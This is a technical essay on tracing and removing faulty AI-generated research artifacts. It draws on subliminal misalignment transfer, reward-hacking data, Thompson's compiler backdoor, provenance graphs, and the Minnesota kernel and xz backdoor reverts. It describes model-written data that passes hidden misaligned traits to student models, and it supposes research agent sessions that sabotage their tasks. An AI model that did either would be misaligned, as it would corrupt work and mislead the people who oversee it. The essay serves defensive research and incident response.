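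The effect also appeared with examples of reward hacking. A model trained only on those examples, under a system prompt that asked for such behaviour, gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the same prompt. When Clarke and colleagues replaced 80% of the examples with clean ones, the rate was 15.7%. They used small models and built the bad data themselves, so it is unknown how often this happens by accident. But a lab can test a dataset by itself, find no effect, and then see one after mixing the dataset with good data.

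H1 could serve the same role as the clean lists if it contains the same kind of task as D2 and all of D2's prompts share a feature, such as a template, that H1 lacks. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, though they haven't tested this. This risk is a reason to keep the generating model's name in the lineage record and out of the training text, where it could become a trigger.

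Screening for harmful content has a similar limit. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### A compiler that corrupts clean source code

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the operating system Unix, described a version of this problem in a 1983 lecture, published the next year as *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His target was the compiler for the language C, which is itself written in C.

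Thompson altered the compiler's source code so that it would insert a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program. He then added code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations into the new compiler. Once he had compiled and installed this version, he could delete both alterations from the source. Anyone who read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, but the installed compiler would put the backdoor into every new copy of either one. Thompson's program worked, and Cox (2023) describes running it in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*.

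Thompson concluded that people can't trust code unless they wrote all of it themselves. That is too pessimistic, because a second compiler can expose the trick. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler worked out how. Call the suspect compiler A and an independent one B:

1. An engineer compiles A's source code with B. The result, X, consists of different bytes from A, because B translates code in its own way, but it should behave as A's source says.
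2. The engineer compiles A's source code again, this time with X.
3. The engineer compares the result with A. If A is honest and the builds are reproducible, the two files are identical.

If A contains Thompson's trick and B does not, the files will differ, even if B has other faults.

D2 is a close parallel, because its text looks clean and the problem is in the model that wrote it. Wheeler's check carries over less well. Two uncompromised compilers should eventually produce the same file, but two uncompromised language models will write different programs for the same request, so a mismatch wouldn't show that either was compromised. A lab could still use an independent model, one with a different base, to write a replacement for D2, which would at least make subliminal transfer less likely.

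### Testing whether one model descends from another

Sometimes nobody recorded where a model came from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a way to test whether one model derives from another using only their responses to prompts. The test compares how often the suspected parent and child give the same output with how often unrelated models do. If the suspected pair's outputs match significantly more often, the test classifies one model as derived from the other.

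On two collections totaling more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the models that the test flagged as descendants really were descendants (its precision), and it caught 80% to 90% of all the real descendants (its recall). Using more prompts reduces the misses, but some descendants have changed so much that they no longer resemble the parent. Precision would be lower in a collection with few descendants, because false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags.

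These error rates are low enough to help decide which models to examine first, but too high to clear a model in a recall. The test is also designed to detect customised versions of a model, whereas M2 learned from text that M1 wrote. If M1 and M2 started from the same base, they would probably agree often whether or not M2 had ever seen D2. The test could still show a lab that two models with lost records share a base, which is useful because subliminal transfer is strongest between such models.

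### What the record for D2 has to contain

A lineage record for D2 needs the exact version of M1, M1's base model and the system prompt, as well as D2's hash and contents. The hash and contents alone don't show the reason to distrust D2. The system prompt is needed because in many of these experiments the teacher's trait came entirely from a prompt that never appeared in the data.

The record should also name any model that selected the data. Feng and colleagues tested logit-linear selection, in which a model with a biased prompt scores existing pairs of answers and the researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs. Student models trained on those pairs often acquired the bias, even when the scoring model had written none of the text. If M1 had chosen which human-written examples went into H1, H1 would be suspect too.

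The lab needs to record M2's base model and training method, so that a dataset that did no harm in one run is inspected again before someone uses it in a different way. With these links recorded, a search starting from the fault in S1 will reach D2 through M1, even if every inspector has approved D2.

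## Finding everything that depends on a bad artifact

Once somebody reports the fault in S1, a program can find its descendants by searching the lineage graph:

1. Mark S1 and put it on a to-do list.
2. Take an artifact off the list and look up everything made directly from it.
3. Mark each of those artifacts that has no mark yet, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

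On the example with eleven artifacts, the search runs like this:

| Taken off the list | Made directly from it | Newly marked |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | D1, R1, C | D1, R1, C |
| D1 | M1 | M1 |
| R1 | P | P |
| C | nothing | none |
| M1 | D2, R1 | D2 |
| P | nothing | none |
| D2 | M2 | M2 |
| M2 | nothing | none |

The search marks seven artifacts besides S1. It adds each artifact to the list only once, even R1, which it meets twice, so it can't loop forever. Because PROV's links point from each artifact back to its inputs, the program first needs an index from each input to the artifacts that used it. After that, the work grows in proportion to the number of links. A million artifacts with three inputs each have three million links, which an ordinary computer can follow in seconds.

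### Why the search marks too much

A mark means only that a fault could have reached an artifact. In *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023) studied about three million package versions from Maven Central, the main public collection of Java software. A search like the one above marked about 40% of them as depending on a package with a known security flaw. The researchers then traced which functions could call which others and found that only 1.2% of the marked versions could reach the flawed code.

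*Not All Dependencies are Equal* (2022) cites a study of 60 JavaScript projects that used a vulnerable version of one package. Up to 73.3% of the projects were safe because they never used the vulnerable part.

Code suits this kind of narrowing, because a program's text shows which functions it can call. Nothing comparable exists for a model's weights.

The search marks report P for a different reason. The fault probably did reach R1, but R2 independently supports P's claim. The search can't account for this because the lineage graph shows that P used both results, not whether the claim needs both.

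### Writing a derivation as a formula

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, showed how to record this for databases. Each original input gets a letter. When a result needs several inputs together, the software multiplies their letters. When a result can be reached in more than one way, the software adds the formulas for each way. A semiring is any set of values with addition and multiplication that follow the familiar rules, including 0 + *a* = *a* and 0 · *a* = 0, but it need not have subtraction or division.

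For the example, the formulas are:

D1 = S1 · D0

M1 = D1 = S1 · D0

R1 = S1 · M1 = S1² · D0

claim in P = R1 + R2 = S1² · D0 + R2

The square shows that R1 uses S1 twice, once through the model and once directly. This doesn't affect whether the claim survives, so the formula can be shortened to S1 · D0 + R2. To discard S1, the lab sets it to zero:

0 · D0 + R2 = R2

The claim can still be derived from R2 alone. The second model, M2, needed both D2 and the human data H1, and D2 came from M1, so M2's formula is S1 · D0 · H1. Setting S1 to zero gives 0 · D0 · H1 = 0, which means that M2 has no recorded derivation without S1. M2 may still work well, but the lab can't justify using it by pointing to how it was made.

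A plain list of inputs doesn't capture this distinction. In an example from Green and colleagues, a query on a small table produces two rows that both list the inputs *r* and *s*. The formula for one row is 2*s*² + *rs*, and for the other it is 2*r*² + *rs*. If *r* turns out to be bad, the first formula becomes 2*s*² and the second becomes zero, but someone with only the lists would have to treat both rows alike.

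The lab can also put other values into the same formula. If every trusted input is 1, ordinary arithmetic counts the derivations, so the claim in P is still supported, but by one derivation instead of two. The lab could instead use the integrity levels from its quarantine, taking the lowest level for a product and the highest for a sum. With S1 at level 0 and everything else at 1, the claim gets level 1 and M2 gets level 0. The simpler rule of always taking the lowest level among the inputs would have held back the claim too.

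An extension for the PostgreSQL database has one function that returns these formulas and another that returns the smallest sets of inputs sufficient for a result, according to its documentation on PGXN.

### Where the formulas stop working

Totals and averages need an addition to the method. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, give the example of a department with salaries of 20, 10 and 15. Deleting the third employee doesn't make the total disappear. It changes the total from 45 to 30. One could store the answer for every possible set of deletions, but *n* employees have 2ⁿ such sets. The researchers instead keep the sum unfinished, with each value tied to its source:

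*p*₁ ⊗ 20 + *p*₂ ⊗ 10 + *p*₃ ⊗ 15

Setting *p*₃ to zero removes 15 from the total. A lab could do the same with an average benchmark score over many runs by keeping each score with a link to its run.

Analyses that rely on something being absent, which mathematicians call non-monotone, are harder to handle. Suppose a filter drops every row on a blocklist that an agent compiled badly. Removing the blocklist should bring rows back, but setting a letter to zero in a formula made of sums and products can only take results away. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) proved in *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference* that any extension of the formulas to such cases breaks some of the usual rules for rearranging a query, for at least some kinds of values. The lab can still trace the filter's output and rerun the filter, but no search will list the missing rows because they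 are not artifacts.

These formulas also describe training poorly. M1 = S1 · D0 treats the whole dataset as one input, which is enough to show that M1 needs attention. If the lab gave each of D1's million rows its own letter and multiplied them, the formula would treat deleting one row as deleting the whole model. Deleting a row would actually shift the weights slightly, by an amount the formula doesn't show. *PrIU* (Wu, Tannen and Davidson, 2020) extended the provenance approach to regression models, which fit a fairly simple equation to data, but large neural networks are much harder.

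A log doesn't record how a person judged the evidence. The plus sign in P's formula is correct only if R2 alone would have been enough to justify the claim. If the author was convinced only by both results together, the right formula is S1 · D0 · R2, and the claim is no longer justified if S1 is bad. Somebody has to ask the author, who may not remember or may now have a reason to say that R2 was enough.

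Citations can form a loop, as when two agent-written reports cite each other for the same claim. Software that only counted citations would keep both reports even after the original evidence had gone. *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues, 2022) discusses rules that can feed back into themselves in this way. The standard definition in that paper requires every derivation to end in original facts, so two claims that support only each other have no derivation and get a zero. Claims in a loop that starts from real evidence have infinitely many derivations, because a derivation can go round the loop any number of times, so counting them gives no useful number.

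### Choosing what to remove

Sometimes the lab doesn't know which artifact is bad, only that a result is wrong, and has to decide which inputs to withdraw. Database researchers call this deletion propagation. *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2002) analyses how hard it is to do this with the least damage to other results.

One of their examples has two tables, one listing which users belong to which groups and the other listing which groups can open which files. Suppose Ann can open a file through 20 groups and an administrator wants to stop this. For each group, the administrator must remove either Ann's membership, which may also cut her off from other files, or the group's access to the file, which may lock out other members. These choices give 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. The administrator can't decide on each group separately,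 because a colleague who belongs to two of the groups loses the file only if both groups lose access to it.

Buneman and colleagues show that the difficulty depends on how a result combines its inputs:

| Formula for the unwanted result | Least damaging removal |
|---|---|
| Alternatives only, such as *a* + *b* + *c* | Easy, because all of them have to go |
| Joint use only, such as *a* · *b* · *c* | Easy, because removing any one is enough, so a program can try each |
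| Alternatives that each combine inputs, such as *a* · *b* + *c* · *d* | NP-hard in general |

For the groups and files, even deciding whether the administrator can stop Ann without affecting anything else is NP-hard. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

This is a statement about the worst cases, and many real ones are manageable. Makhija and Gatterbauer (2024), in *Is Integer Linear Programming All You Need for Deletion Propagation?*, turn the problem into one that standard optimisation software can solve. Every input gets a variable *x*, which is 1 if the lab removes it and 0 if it stays. For an unwanted result with the formula S2 · D3 + S4 · D6, where all four are new inputs, the conditions are

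*x*(S2) + *x*(D3) ≥ 1 and *x*(S4) + *x*(D6) ≥ 1

The solver then looks for the values that do the least harm. The method covers all previously studied versions of the problem and is fast in every case already known to be easy. Its speed depends heavily on how the conditions are written. In one experiment, a better formulation cut the running time from over three hours to under 20 seconds.

The least damaging removal may not remove the faulty artifact. Suppose the error is in dataset D3, but half of the lab's work uses D3 and almost nothing uses S2. The solver will drop S2, and the lab will go on trusting D3. Such a calculation seems reasonable for choosing what to suspend while people look for the cause, but not for identifying it.

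### How fast taint spreads

A simple model, offered here only as an illustration, shows why delay is costly. Suppose that each new artifact uses *k* earlier ones, picked at random, and that a share *f* of the collection is tainted. The new artifact is clean only if all *k* inputs are clean, so it is tainted with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

With *f* = 2% and *k* = 3, this is 5.9%, almost three times the share in the existing collection. Each such artifact can then be an input to later ones.

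For small *f*, the probability is about *kf*. If *T* of *N* artifacts are tainted, then *f* = *T*/*N*, and each new artifact raises *T* by about *kT*/*N* on average. *T* therefore grows by about *k*% whenever *N* grows by 1%, so *T* grows as *N*^*k* and the tainted share, *T*/*N*, grows as *N*^(*k*−1). With *k* = 3, doubling the collection roughly quadruples the tainted share, from 2% to nearly 8%. The exact figure is lower, 7.3%, because the approximation counts an artifact twice if two of its inputs are tainted.

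| Size of the collection | Tainted share, *k* = 1 | Tainted share, *k* = 2 | Tainted share, *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 times | 2% | 3.9% | 7.3% |
| 4 times | 2% | 7.5% | 22% |
| 8 times | 2% | 14% | 48% |
| 16 times | 2% | 25% | 71% |

If agents doubled a lab's collection every month, a fault that went unnoticed for four months could affect most of it. Software faults often last much longer. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) reports that in npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, it took about four years and eleven months from the first vulnerable release for half of the vulnerabilities to get a fix.

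The table counts suspect artifacts, but the number that are actually faulty may follow a different trend. If a fault passes along each link with probability *p*, the faulty share scales roughly as *N*^(*kp*−1). With *k* = 3 and *p* = 0.3, the exponent is −0.1, so the faulty share slowly shrinks while the suspect share keeps rising. A lab in that position would spend more and more of its time checking artifacts that are fine.

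### What real dependency networks look like

*Universal distribution of component frequencies in biological and technological systems* (Pang and Maslov, 2013) compared almost the same model with a release of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, that had 33,473 packages. Each package listed 4.7 direct dependencies on average, but many were redundant because the package already needed them through another package. Without the redundant ones the average was 2.4, and a model with *k* = 2 closely matched how the number of direct and indirect dependents varied from package to package. With *k* = 2, the tainted share would double when the collection doubled. A lab that estimated *k* by counting every recorded input, including redundant ones, would probably overestimate how fast the taint spreads.

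The same model implies that about √*N* packages end up as dependencies of nearly all the others, or roughly 180 packages for Ubuntu. But Pang and Maslov fitted the model to one snapshot and didn't observe taint growing over time.

The assumption of random choice clearly fails in practice. *Node package manager's dependency network robustness* (2021) found that the number of packages that directly use a given npm package follows a power law, so a few are used by enormous numbers of packages and most by very few. The effect of a fault therefore depends more on which package contains it than on any average.

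Robinson and colleagues looked up the dependencies of 1.08 million npm packages. Known vulnerabilities originated in only 1,083 packages, less than 0.1% of the database, yet 21.6% of the sampled packages depended on at least one of them. Half of all the cases came from 23 vulnerabilities. However, 39% of the packages had no dependencies and so could not inherit a vulnerability.

PyPI looks similar. *PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) found an average of 2.6 direct dependencies per package across the 378,573 packages it could analyse. Starting from 67 known vulnerabilities, it found 141,044 packages (37%) whose requirements allow a vulnerable version somewhere among their dependencies. urllib3, a package for making web requests, was involved in 71% of these. The true number may be higher, since the study could not work out the dependencies of another 38.6% of PyPI's packages.

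Some evidence suggests that reach increases as a collection grows. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) calculated that an average npm package affected about 230 others in 2018, and that this number had risen since npm began. *I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (2021) reports a faster-than-linear rise for PyPI. Both results fit the general direction of the model, but neither tests its exponent. Research agents may also choose their inputs differently from programmers. If they mostly extend whatever currently has the best score, as agents on a shared forum might, dependencies could be even more concentrated.

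### When a link is missing

All of these searches assume that the record is complete. In the example, the damage from one unrecorded link depends on where it is:

| Missing link | Descendants that the search misses |
|---|---|
| S1 to D1 | D1, M1, D2, M2 |
| D1 to M1 | M1, D2, M2 |
| M1 to D2 | D2, M2 |
| D2 to M2 | M2 |
| R1 to P | P |
| S1 to C | C |
| S1 to R1, or M1 to R1 | none |

Losing the link from S1 to D1 hides more than half of the descendants, including both models. Losing either link into R1 hides nothing, because the search can still reach R1 through the other. Longer chains are more likely to be missing a link. If the lab records each link with an independent probability of 95%, the chance that all four links from S1 to M2 are present is 0.95⁴, or 81%. In PyPI, the average path to a possibly vulnerable version had about six steps, for which the same calculation gives 74%.

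Stopping the search early has a similar effect. A lab that warned only the direct users of S1 would notify the people responsible for D1, R1 and C, three of the seven. Among the Maven packages that really could reach flawed code, Mir and colleagues found 55.8% by looking only at direct dependencies and 94% by going three levels deep.

Marking too much and marking too little have different costs. Someone can examine a wrongly marked artifact and clear it, whereas nobody has a reason to examine an artifact that the search missed. A check is worth making if

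probability of a fault × cost of missing it > cost of the check

If a check takes one hour and a missed fault would waste 50 hours, the lab should check anything with more than a 2% chance of being faulty. At Maven's rate of 1.2%, checking every marked package by hand would take more time than it saved. It would be better to mark widely and then use software to narrow the list. Doing this took Mir and colleagues about two months on a server with 128 processor cores, or less than two seconds per package version.

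The lab should also distinguish certain descendants from possible ones. Mahon and colleagues do this by comparing the versions a package accepts with those known to be vulnerable. Exposure is guaranteed if all the accepted versions are vulnerable, as it was for 4,655 packages, and possible if only some are, as it was for the 141,044. A lab can apply the same test when a log names a file but not its version. It can also add "possible" links wherever the record has a known gap, for example from S1 to anything an agent wrote during an unlogged session in which it could open S1. It can do the same for notes in an agent's memory.

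Missing links are most dangerous when the lab uses formulas to clear an artifact. The plain search marks P because of R1, whatever the record contains about R2. The formula clears P's claim because the record shows no link between S1 and R2. But if the other group had copied S1 without recording it and run it on its own data, E1, the true formula would be S1 · D0 + S1 · E1, which is zero when S1 is zero. So before the lab takes the mark off P, someone should ask the other group which scripts it used.

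## Removing code after others have built on it

Once a lab has listed its suspect artifacts, the code is usually the easiest to remove because Git keeps every earlier version of a project. The difficult part is dealing with what people have written since the bad change.

### What a revert does

When git reverts a commit, it adds a new commit on top of the current code. The new commit deletes the lines that the original added and restores the ones it removed. Both commits stay in the history, so a later reader can see what happened, and an engineer can undo the revert by reverting that commit too.

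A revert takes out one change and keeps the rest, unlike a rollback, which returns the whole project to an older version and discards everything added since. If later edits have touched the same lines, git reports a conflict, and a person has to decide what those lines should now contain. When several commits build on one another, reverting the newest first helps, because each revert then applies to the code as its own commit left it.

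Suppose that the agent in the example with eleven artifacts wrote the cleaning script, S1, in two commits. The first created the script. The second made three changes:

- It dropped answers shorter than 20 characters. This is the fault, because it throws away honest answers such as "I don't know".
- It added a function that counts words.
- It changed the function that reports how long a person took to answer, from minutes to seconds.

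The lab decides to revert the second commit. The result depends on what people have done in the meantime, including the programmer who built the code C on S1:

| Later work | Result of the revert |
|---|---|
| Nobody has used or edited S1 | It works, and the fault is gone |
| A colleague changed the limit from 20 characters to 15 | Conflict, because both changes affect the same line |
| C calls the word-counting function | No conflict, but C stops with an error |
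| C divides the answer time by 60 to get minutes | No conflict, but C's results are wrong |

Git finds no conflict in the last two cases because it compares lines of text within a file, and C is in a different file. The change of unit does more harm than the missing function, which makes C fail the first time it calls that function. For an answer that took three minutes, S1 used to report 180 seconds, which C converted to 3 minutes. After the revert, S1 reports 3 minutes, and C converts that to 0.05 without an error message. A good set of tests for C would catch both problems, so after reverting S1 the lab should rerun the tests of every program that descends from it.

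The lab could instead write a new commit that removes only the length limit. This is often called fixing forward, and it leaves C undisturbed. It makes sense if the lab distrusts one line, but not if it distrusts the agent, because everything else the agent wrote stays in place.

### The University of Minnesota's commits

The Linux kernel project faced this choice on a large scale in 2021. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent kernel maintainers several deliberately flawed patches (proposed changes) under two false names to test whether reviewers would catch them. According to the timeline in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021), the group then sent nothing for seven months. In April 2021, poor-quality patches began to arrive from the university. They came from another researcher's experimental bug-finding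 tool, but many developers assumed that the earlier experiment had resumed.

On 20 April Greg Kroah-Hartman asked the project to stop accepting the university's patches. The next day he posted 190 reverts, which he called the "easy" ones (Kroah-Hartman (2021), in *[PATCH 000/190] Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits*). Another 68 commits needed manual work, in some cases because other developers had already reverted or fixed them.

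About a quarter of the 258 commits could not be reverted automatically, even though conditions were favourable. The 190 successful reverts would have deleted 826 lines and restored 306, or about six lines each. Most of the commits were small bug fixes that added a missing check, which other code rarely calls. An agent's commit that adds a whole script, as in S1, gives other people much more to build on.

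The maintainer Linus Walleij saw nothing wrong with two of the patches, and Kroah-Hartman dropped both reverts. By the end of the first night, reviewers had asked him to drop 24 of the 190 reverts, according to Mukherjee (2021), in *[resend] revert series of umn.edu commits for v5.11.y*. Mukherjee had prepared the other 166 for seven older versions of the kernel, which the project maintains in parallel. The developer Sasha Levin asked for a delay so that the old versions wouldn't diverge from the main one, and Kroah-Hartman agreed. The delay helped, because most of the 166 reverts would have removed correct code from those seven versions too.

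At the end of April, an LWN article quoted in destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reported that even the "easy" reverts had needed manual review. The editor counted 42 patches still due for removal.

On 5 May Mason and colleagues, who made up the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, published the results for all 435 commits that they had connected with the group:

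| Finding | Commits | What the project did |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 349 | Kept them |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 | Planned to revert them and correct any remaining problem |
| Already fixed or reverted by other developers | 25 | Nothing further |
| No longer relevant, because the code had since gone | 12 | Nothing |
| Older than the research group | 9 | Kept them |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 | Reverted it |

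The review found that 80% of the university's work was correct. Kroah-Hartman had concluded that almost all of it was wrong because others had already repaired so many of the commits.

One of the 39 was also a valid change. Its author had meant to plant a bug but misunderstood how that part of the kernel works, so the patch was harmless. The project removed it anyway, because the author had submitted it under a false name and the kernel doesn't accept contributions from people known to be hiding their identity.

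That leaves 64 faulty commits, about 15% of the total. Other developers had found 25 of them during their normal work. Machek (2021), in *[PATCH 0/7] Second set of revertion of all of the umn.edu commits* called the group's error rate "pretty much 'normal'". He may be right, but the board didn't re-review a comparable set of commits from anyone else, so there is no figure to compare with the 15%.

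### Finding the commits and repairing the damage

The first series of reverts covered commits from the university's own email addresses. The deliberately flawed patches had come from Gmail accounts, so the series missed the only one that a maintainer had accepted. The board then searched more widely, for commits from the researchers' addresses at earlier and later employers, commits whose descriptions mentioned the researchers, and other people's commits described as fixes to theirs. This was a search of a lineage graph pieced together from clues in the commit messages.

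The board's list still missed an address. The university pointed out, in a reply to the report quoted in Cook (2021), that a visiting student had sent four patches from another Gmail account. Maintainers had accepted none of them. The board could complete its list only because the people under suspicion were cooperating by then.

Kroah-Hartman (2021), in *[PATCH 00/69] "Revert and fix properly" patch series based on umn.edu re-review*, set out the repairs on 3 May. Seven commits needed only a revert, while the other 31 also needed a correct replacement afterward, because most of the flawed commits were failed attempts to fix real bugs, and just removing them would have brought back the original fault. For example, one patch for a graphics driver detected an error but let the driver continue. Kroah-Hartman wrote in the revert that the driver would "fail horribly right afterward".

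The final batch, sent to Linus Torvalds on 20 May, contained 37 reverts, the replacement fixes, and one revert of a revert, which restored a patch to a sound driver. Kroah-Hartman (2021), in *[GIT PULL] Char/Misc driver fixes for 5.13-rc3*, the accompanying message, thanked more than 80 developers for their help with the review and the fixes. One person had posted the original 190 reverts within a day of calling for the ban, but finding out which ones to keep took a month.

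### Reverting everything first, or reviewing first

Kroah-Hartman argued that it was safer to revert everything first and then restore whatever turned out to be valid. In the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader argued that a project's first duty is to its users, so it should immediately revert anything suspicious, even if only by association, until somebody clears it. Another replied that nobody can blindly revert 400 patches going back to 2018.

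Several kernel developers thought the giant revert would do more damage than the experiment had. In the exchange that Kroah-Hartman was answering on 23 April, Jason Gunthorpe feared it would lower the kernel's quality, and Doug Ledford agreed. Ledford also pointed out that the series didn't cover the email addresses used to send the malicious patches.

Viro (2021) raised a more basic difficulty in the same thread. Suppose somebody in the distrusted group reports a real bug and posts a fix with a valid proof that it is correct. The project could leave the bug in place, which is unattractive, or write a different fix, which isn't always feasible. Even a maintainer who hasn't looked at the first fix may write the same one. This argument seems right for short patches, because a two-line fix has the same effect whoever wrote it, and a competent reader can check all of it. It is weaker for a change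 of 2,000 lines, where someone could have hidden a fault that no reader finds.

Ts'o (2021) defended the series as less drastic than it looked, because the reverts were going through normal review and wouldn't enter the upcoming kernel release. Maintainers therefore had time to drop a revert, or to re-apply a patch if its revert had gone in.

So the kernel maintainers did review the commits before removing them, although Kroah-Hartman had announced the opposite. The series of reverts changed the default, so that a suspect commit would be removed unless somebody examined and defended it. This gave maintainers a reason to look soon. It seems a good way to run such a review, as long as the reverts don't take effect before people have had time to object. In a neglected part of a project, though, a lack of objections may only mean that nobody is there to review the code.

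A rough calculation shows what the two sides disagreed about. Let *b* be the number of bad commits and *g* the number of good ones. Let *H* be the harm per day from leaving a bad commit in place, and *L* the harm per day from doing without a good one. Reverting everything during the review does less harm than leaving everything in place if

*b* × *H* > *g* × *L*

With the kernel's eventual figures of 39 and 349, this means that *H* must be about nine times *L*. If the bad commits are honest mistakes, the two are probably similar, because a failed bug fix leaves roughly the bug that it was meant to remove. Reviewing first is then clearly better. If even one of the commits is a deliberate backdoor, *H* could be thousands of times *L*, and reverting first wins easily. On 21 April nobody could be sure which case applied. (The formula leaves out the work of re-applying good commits and the risk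 of breaking code that relies on them, both of which count against reverting first.)

Cook (2021), who had posted the board's report, later agreed that some of the project's messages should have distinguished malicious changes from valid fixes more clearly. The project had publicly described the university's patches from before August 2020 as submitted in "bad faith", though they were honest attempts to fix bugs. A lab can wrongly discredit the people who worked with an agent, even though it can't insult the agent itself in the same way.

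### Going back to an older release of xz

The backdoor found in the compression program xz in 2024 was clearly deliberate. A maintainer known as Jia Tan had made and signed the two releases that contained it, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. A distributor can act quickly in such a case if it still has an older version. The changelog of the xz package, Debian (2025), shows that the security team replaced the package in Debian's unstable collection with version 5.4.5 on 28 March, a day before the public announcement.

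The team numbered the replacement 5.6.1+really5.4.5 because Debian's installer normally replaces a package only with a higher-numbered version. Machines that already had 5.6.1 would not have installed a package numbered 5.4.5.

This was a rollback, which removed good changes and bad ones together. It caused little disruption, because 5.6.0 had entered unstable only on 26 February and few other programs could have come to depend on it. Rolling back the kernel was not an option, because the Minnesota commits went back three years and were mixed in with far more commits by other people. Returning to a kernel from before the first Minnesota commit would have discarded all of that work too.

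But Jia Tan had also made and signed the release files for 5.4.5. In Debian's *consider downgrading xz-utils further*, a developer called the rollback an emergency stop-gap. The team knew which versions activated the malicious code, but not everything the code did, or whether Jia Tan had prepared for it in earlier releases. Gentoo had gone back to 5.4.2, and Debian's stable release still had 5.4.1.

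If people can't trust an author and don't know what to look for, the only versions they can accept without reading the code are those from before the author's first commit. Version 5.4.2 doesn't qualify because it already contained Jia Tan's commits, even though Lasse Collin, the project's lead developer, made its release files himself. Collin's later review starts with commits from December 2022, so version 5.4.1, which Debian imported in January 2023, doesn't qualify either.

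Each step back also removes other people's bug fixes, along with functions that other programs have started to call. Even the short step to 5.4.5 caused such trouble. A program compiled with xz 5.6 may use functions introduced in that version, so its package requires xz 5.6.0 or later. The rolled-back package met that requirement because its version number, 5.6.1+really5.4.5, counts as later than 5.6.0, but it lacked those functions. An installer could accept the combination, and the program would fail to run.

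Debian returned to the 5.6 series in mid-June with the cleaned-up 5.6.2. On 3 July, after a report from the developer Ben Hutchings, it raised the version required for those functions to 5.6.2, citing "the revert". This fix came three months after the rollback, which had taken one upload.

### Reading every commit

Collin went through Jia Tan's commits one at a time while distributors stayed on old versions. Larhzu (2024), Collin's account under his username, dates the first review notes to 15 April and the complete notes to 29 May. Clean releases of xz came out the same day, two months after the announcement.

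The notes, which Collin published on the project's site, Tukaani, mark commit after commit as "OK". Several techniques shortened the work:

- Collin established that the older branches contained only copies of commits from the main branch, so one review covered all of them.
- Where a change had taken many small steps, he reviewed only the final result.
- Code that had since disappeared from the project needed no review.
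- For some large but mechanical changes he used a command that filters out the intended edit. One series replaced quotation marks throughout the project, and with those cancelled out, anything left over would have been suspicious.

Most of the faults he found were ordinary, such as a memory leak in a test and a copying error that broke a check for one compiler. He had already corrected many of them when they first came in. He also kept some additions he considered useless but harmless.

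One fault was sabotage of xz's support for Landlock, a Linux feature that limits the damage a compromised program can do. xz's build instructions test whether a machine supports Landlock. A commit of 26 February added a full stop at the start of a line in that test, so the test always failed and the protection stayed off. Velvindron (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, used git's record of who last changed each line to trace the full stop to Jia Tan. Collin had fixed it on 30 March, the day after the announcement.

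Removing only the known backdoor from xz would have left a protection disabled by a stray full stop, which looks like a typo. That is a good reason to read everything a distrusted author wrote. Debian's rollback to version 5.4.5 also removed the full stop, without anyone having to find it, because that version was older than the commit that added it.

Collin also checked the release files that Jia Tan had made, from 5.4.3 to 5.4.6 and one older release. He compared them with the repository, rebuilt the translation files and got identical copies. He found nothing malicious. Debian's first choice, 5.4.5, had therefore been safe, though nobody could have known that in March.

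The review may have missed things, because Collin was rereading code he had mostly accepted the first time and he skipped the folder that holds the project's GitHub settings. A second reader might have caught more. But Collin knew the code better than anyone else, and by then he knew he was looking for sabotage.

The names on the commits did not reliably show who had written the code. Jia Tan had submitted a new file that Collin had written almost entirely. Jia Tan had also put another commit in Collin's name, by agreement, because Collin had done much of the work. Automatically removing everything under Jia Tan's name would have deleted some of Collin's code and left some of Jia Tan's.

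The project also had to decide whether to erase the malicious files from its history. That would have meant dropping eight commits and rewriting every later one, which would have changed their IDs. The main benefit would have been to stop antivirus programs from flagging the files. The files can do nothing without a trigger that was never in the repository, so the project deleted them from the current code and left the history alone. Keeping the history seems the right default for a research lab, because investigators may need to see exactly what the bad commit did. Secrets such as passwords are an exception, because anyone can read them for as long as they stay in the history.

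### What changes when agents wrote the code

In both cases most of the suspect work was sound, and people could find it because nearly every commit had a name or an address attached. Research agents' work may be harder to trace. A search by author can't separate an agent's commits from an engineer's if the agent uses the engineer's account, or from other agents' commits if they share a service account. Having the lab's own software mark each commit with the session and model version would solve both problems.

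With AI agents, the right group to search for may also be larger. Five researchers at one university can have quite different habits, but a thousand sessions of one model version run on the same weights, so if one session sabotaged its task, that is evidence about the others. These sessions are also likely to repeat themselves, which helps a little because an engineer who has found one stray full stop can search the rest of the code for more.

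Volume is the bigger difference. The 435 kernel commits had accumulated mostly over three years. A lab whose agents produce 200 commits a day reaches that number in just over two days. Suppose that the lab loses confidence in a model after three months, and that a person needs 15 minutes to re-review a commit. (Both the output and the 15 minutes are invented for illustration.)

| | Kernel review | Three months of agent output |
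|---|---|---|
| Commits | 435 | 18,000 |
| Hours at 15 minutes each | 109 | 4,500 |
| Hours for each of 80 reviewers | 1.4 | 56 |

Few labs could spare 80 people for a week and a half of uninterrupted reading, so AI reviewers would have to do much of the work. Suppose that 9% of the 18,000 commits need removing, as in the kernel, and that an AI reviewer flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. People would then have to read about 3,100 flagged commits, which takes roughly 775 hours instead of 4,500. But the AI reviewer would also have missed about 160 commits that need removing.

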